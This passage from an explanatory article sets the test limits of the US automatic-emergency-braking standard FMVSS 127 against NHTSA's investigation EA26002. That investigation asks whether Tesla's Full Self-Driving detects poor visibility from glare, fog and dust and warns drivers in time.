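The standard has no tests between 0.2 and 2,000 lux, a range that includes dusk and most lit streets. A car that passes the tests above and below this range will probably do well within it, but the irregular brightness violations that VeriVis found give some reason for doubt.

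### Steel plates and parked cars

The part of FMVSS 127 closest to an invariance property is its limit on braking for no reason. In one test, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadworks. In another, it drives between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart. In both, automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 metres per second squared) to any deceleration from the driver's own braking.

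Here the change to the scene is a harmless object, the output is the braking, and the tolerance is 0.25 g. If the car wouldn't brake on an empty road, the requirement amounts to

$$f(\text{road with plate}) - f(\text{empty road}) < 0.25\,g.$$

The standard pairs an invariance requirement, that a car not brake falsely, with tests of whether it brakes for pedestrians. A car that never braked by itself would meet the false-braking requirement but fail the pedestrian tests. Both false-braking tests take place in daylight, so a car that brakes for shadows cast by its own headlights could pass them.

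### Conditions that the tests leave out

NHTSA doesn't test in rain or snow, or when fog, smoke, ash or other particles affect visibility. The sensors must be clean, and the car may not pass under bridges or overhead signs, so the tests exclude tunnel exits. NHTSA also doesn't test with a tilted camera. The track slopes by at most 1%, and the car approaches in a straight line, so its body hardly leans.

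NHTSA also doesn't run the daylight tests when the sun is less than 15 degrees above the horizon and the car is heading within 25 degrees of directly towards or away from it. Those headings make up 100 of the compass's 360 degrees. The sun takes at least an hour to climb 15 degrees, so on an east-west road the exclusion can cover much of a winter commute.

These limits make the tests repeatable, since darkness is easier to reproduce across laboratories than fog. But passing them doesn't show how a system performs in glare or fog.

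The standard requires a warning instead of steady performance when a sensor is blocked. The system must continuously monitor for malfunctions, including poor performance "caused solely by sensor obstructions", and show the driver a warning light. Mud on the lens clearly counts as an obstruction, but glare and fog probably don't, because they don't cover the sensor. The same clause requires the light whenever the system adjusts its own performance so that it will no longer meet the braking requirements. This could apply in fog if the system detects the fog and adjusts its performance in response. The standard sets no time limit for the warning and has no test for it.

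FMVSS 127 will apply only to vehicles built from September 1, 2029, or a year later for manufacturers that produce fewer than 5,000 vehicles a year for the US market. In November 2024 NHTSA granted parts of several petitions to change the rule, clarifying the warning signals and correcting an error in the test with the hidden pedestrian. Carmakers challenged the rule in a federal appeals court in January 2025. As of August 6, 2026, the eCFR still gave the 2029 date and listed no amendment to the standard later than December 2024.

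### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

NHTSA can also act against a defect in conditions that no standard covers. Its investigation EA26002 concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's camera-only driver-assistance system, which a person must supervise. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when camera visibility is poor.

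NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, in October 2024 after four reported crashes. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage. The document that closed the preliminary evaluation and the one that opened the engineering analysis are both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026).

| | Preliminary evaluation | Engineering analysis |
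|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 17, 2024 | March 18, 2026 |
| Vehicles (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Model years | 2016–2024 | 2016–2026 |
| Crashes | 4 at the start, 9 at the end | 9, plus 6 possibly related incidents |
| Main question | Does FSD detect poor visibility and respond appropriately? | Does FSD detect that its own performance has degraded and alert the driver in time? |

One of the nine crashes, in November 2023, killed a person. NHTSA's table lists two incidents with injuries but one injured person and one death, so the fatal crash is probably one of those two incidents. E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode* reports two injuries and one death, but the two seems to be the number of incidents, not of injured people.

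The ratio of nine crashes to 3.2 million vehicles is a poor measure of risk, because the 3.2 million counts cars equipped with FSD, whether or not anyone uses it. The relevant exposure is the distance these cars drive on FSD in glare, fog or dust. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

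### What the system failed to detect

In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until "immediately before the crash occurred". Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, where FSD did not detect its degraded state or warned the driver too late. In each of these additional crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

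A driving system should keep its output steady or raise an alarm. In those further crashes FSD did neither. It failed to keep track of the vehicle ahead and did not warn the driver in time. NHTSA based its case on the missing warning rather than the tracking failure, and defines the problem as a failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately".

The case therefore depends on whether FSD recognises when its visibility is degraded, not on whether its performance stays steady. This is narrower than the preliminary evaluation, which also covered whether FSD responded appropriately to poor visibility. The narrower question is more practical for a regulator because a camera system can detect dust even when it can't detect a truck completely hidden by it. If NHTSA expected FSD to detect the truck, Tesla could reasonably argue that the agency was demanding the impossible.

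Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on June 28, 2024, the day after it submitted its report of the fatal crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had been running it. In March 2026, NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

### Which conditions count

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency defines reduced visibility as circumstances "that the vehicle cannot clear", such as particles in the air or light sources that prevent the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. According to a footnote, headlights may clear darkness, wipers may clear ordinary rain, and exposure compensation may deal with light shining into the camera.

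This definition separates changes in light that the car can compensate for from those it can't, while a single brightness range would combine them. An invariance property makes sense for the first kind, because the car's driving has no obvious reason to get worse. For the second, what matters is whether the system detects the change. The definition only sets the scope of one investigation, but an engineer could use the same division when choosing a brightness range.

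Comparing the letter with FMVSS 127 shows how little the two overlap.

| Condition | Does FMVSS 127 test it? | Is it within the scope of EA26002? |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Yes, for pedestrians | Not if headlights clear it |
| Ordinary rain | No | Not if wipers clear it |
| Glare from a low sun | No | Yes, if the car cannot compensate |
| Fog | No | Yes |
| Dust in the air | No | Yes |

A car could pass every test in the standard and still have the defect that NHTSA alleges.

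### The time available for a warning

Several of NHTSA's requests would produce the figures needed for a requirement to raise an alarm. Tesla must list the poor-visibility conditions that FSD recognises and keeps driving in, those it recognises and responds to by handing over control, and those it cannot recognise. NHTSA also asks how long FSD takes to recognise poor visibility after the cause first comes into view, and how long after recognition it issues the alert and hands over control.

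Suppose a dust cloud comes into view 6 seconds before a car would reach a stopped truck. If the system takes 3 seconds to recognise the dust and another second to alert the driver, the driver has 2 seconds left, less than the 2.7 seconds that Ul Haq and colleagues allow for a driver's reaction. The system would therefore fail even though it detected the dust correctly. To leave the driver enough time, recognition and alert together could take at most 3.3 seconds.

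According to the letter, a 2024 update changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A supervising driver should be looking at the road and may not notice a silent yellow message on a screen. NHTSA asks which tests and measurements led to the change.

NHTSA also asks Tesla for the training data and error counts of two versions of its detection software, called Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. The counts include both false alarms and missed detections, because a designer can reduce one by accepting more of the other. Suppose blinding glare occurs on 10 of 1,000 drives. A sensitive detector catches 9 of the 10 but also raises false alarms on 5% of the other drives, or about 50, so drivers may start to ignore it. A higher threshold might reduce the false alarms to 10 but catch only 5 of the 10 cases of glare. NHTSA asks Tesla to describe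 any such trade-off in updates since April 2023 that reduced false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility.

### Steady performance and the missing radar

Other requests in the letter do concern steady performance. Tesla must state the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify an object, and how accurately it measures relative speed. It must give each figure for clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare.

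These numbers would show how far the system is from invariance. If it detected a stopped car from 150 metres away in clear air but only 40 metres away in glare, a vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second would reach the car 2 seconds after detection instead of 7.5. NHTSA doesn't say how large a drop would be too large. It says it wants the figures to illustrate the system's operating limits, which would also help it judge when an alert should appear.

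Two requests point to possible ways of making performance steadier. One concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Radar works much better than a camera through fog and dust, so a car with radar might have kept track of a vehicle ahead that its cameras lost. The title alone doesn't show that the document supports this, but if it does, it would weaken the argument that steady performance was impossible in these crashes.

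NHTSA also asks about "direct photon-counting", a way of processing camera signals. According to NHTSA, Tesla has said publicly, including on an April 2025 earnings call, that this capability eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If so, it would be fair to expect the car to drive steadily in glare. The method is unlikely to help as much in dust or thick fog, which block the light before it reaches the camera. NHTSA asks Tesla to provide its test results and to state, for each crash, whether the capability was installed and whether it would have helped.

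The letter also lists fifteen public statements and asks whether each is accurate. They include a post by Elon Musk that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" and a statement from Tesla that FSD can drive in "whiteout conditions". A carmaker cannot easily exclude difficult weather from the operational design domain while telling customers that the system works in all weather. Social media posts don't formally define the domain, but they may affect how closely drivers watch the road.

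### Tesla's answers

Tesla had until August 12, 2026 to reply. A company that fails to answer fully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. On August 5, Tesla asked for six more weeks on eight of the 24 requests, and NHTSA agreed the next day, moving the deadline for those eight to September 23 (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026).

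The eight requests include those about crash data, test results, software changes, driver alerts, "Radar Saves Us" and photon counting. The August date still applied to the questions about which conditions FSD can recognise, how far it can detect objects in fog and glare, and why the alert no longer has a chime.

The public may never see much of this material. During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla asked for confidential treatment of an entire reply, so no public version exists, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). In March 2026, Tesla also asked for confidential treatment of marked material in a submission about eight incidents (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026). Without the error counts and detection distances, outside researchers can't check whether the detection system works or compare it with published monitors such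 as Ayerdi and colleagues'.

The August memo leaves the investigation open, with no finding that FSD is defective. The July letter requires Tesla to state, for every software change related to the alleged defect, whether it intends to file a safety recall and, if not, to give its technical or legal reasons. E&E News reports that if NHTSA finds a safety defect and Tesla issues no recall, a panel would consider whether the agency needs to force one.
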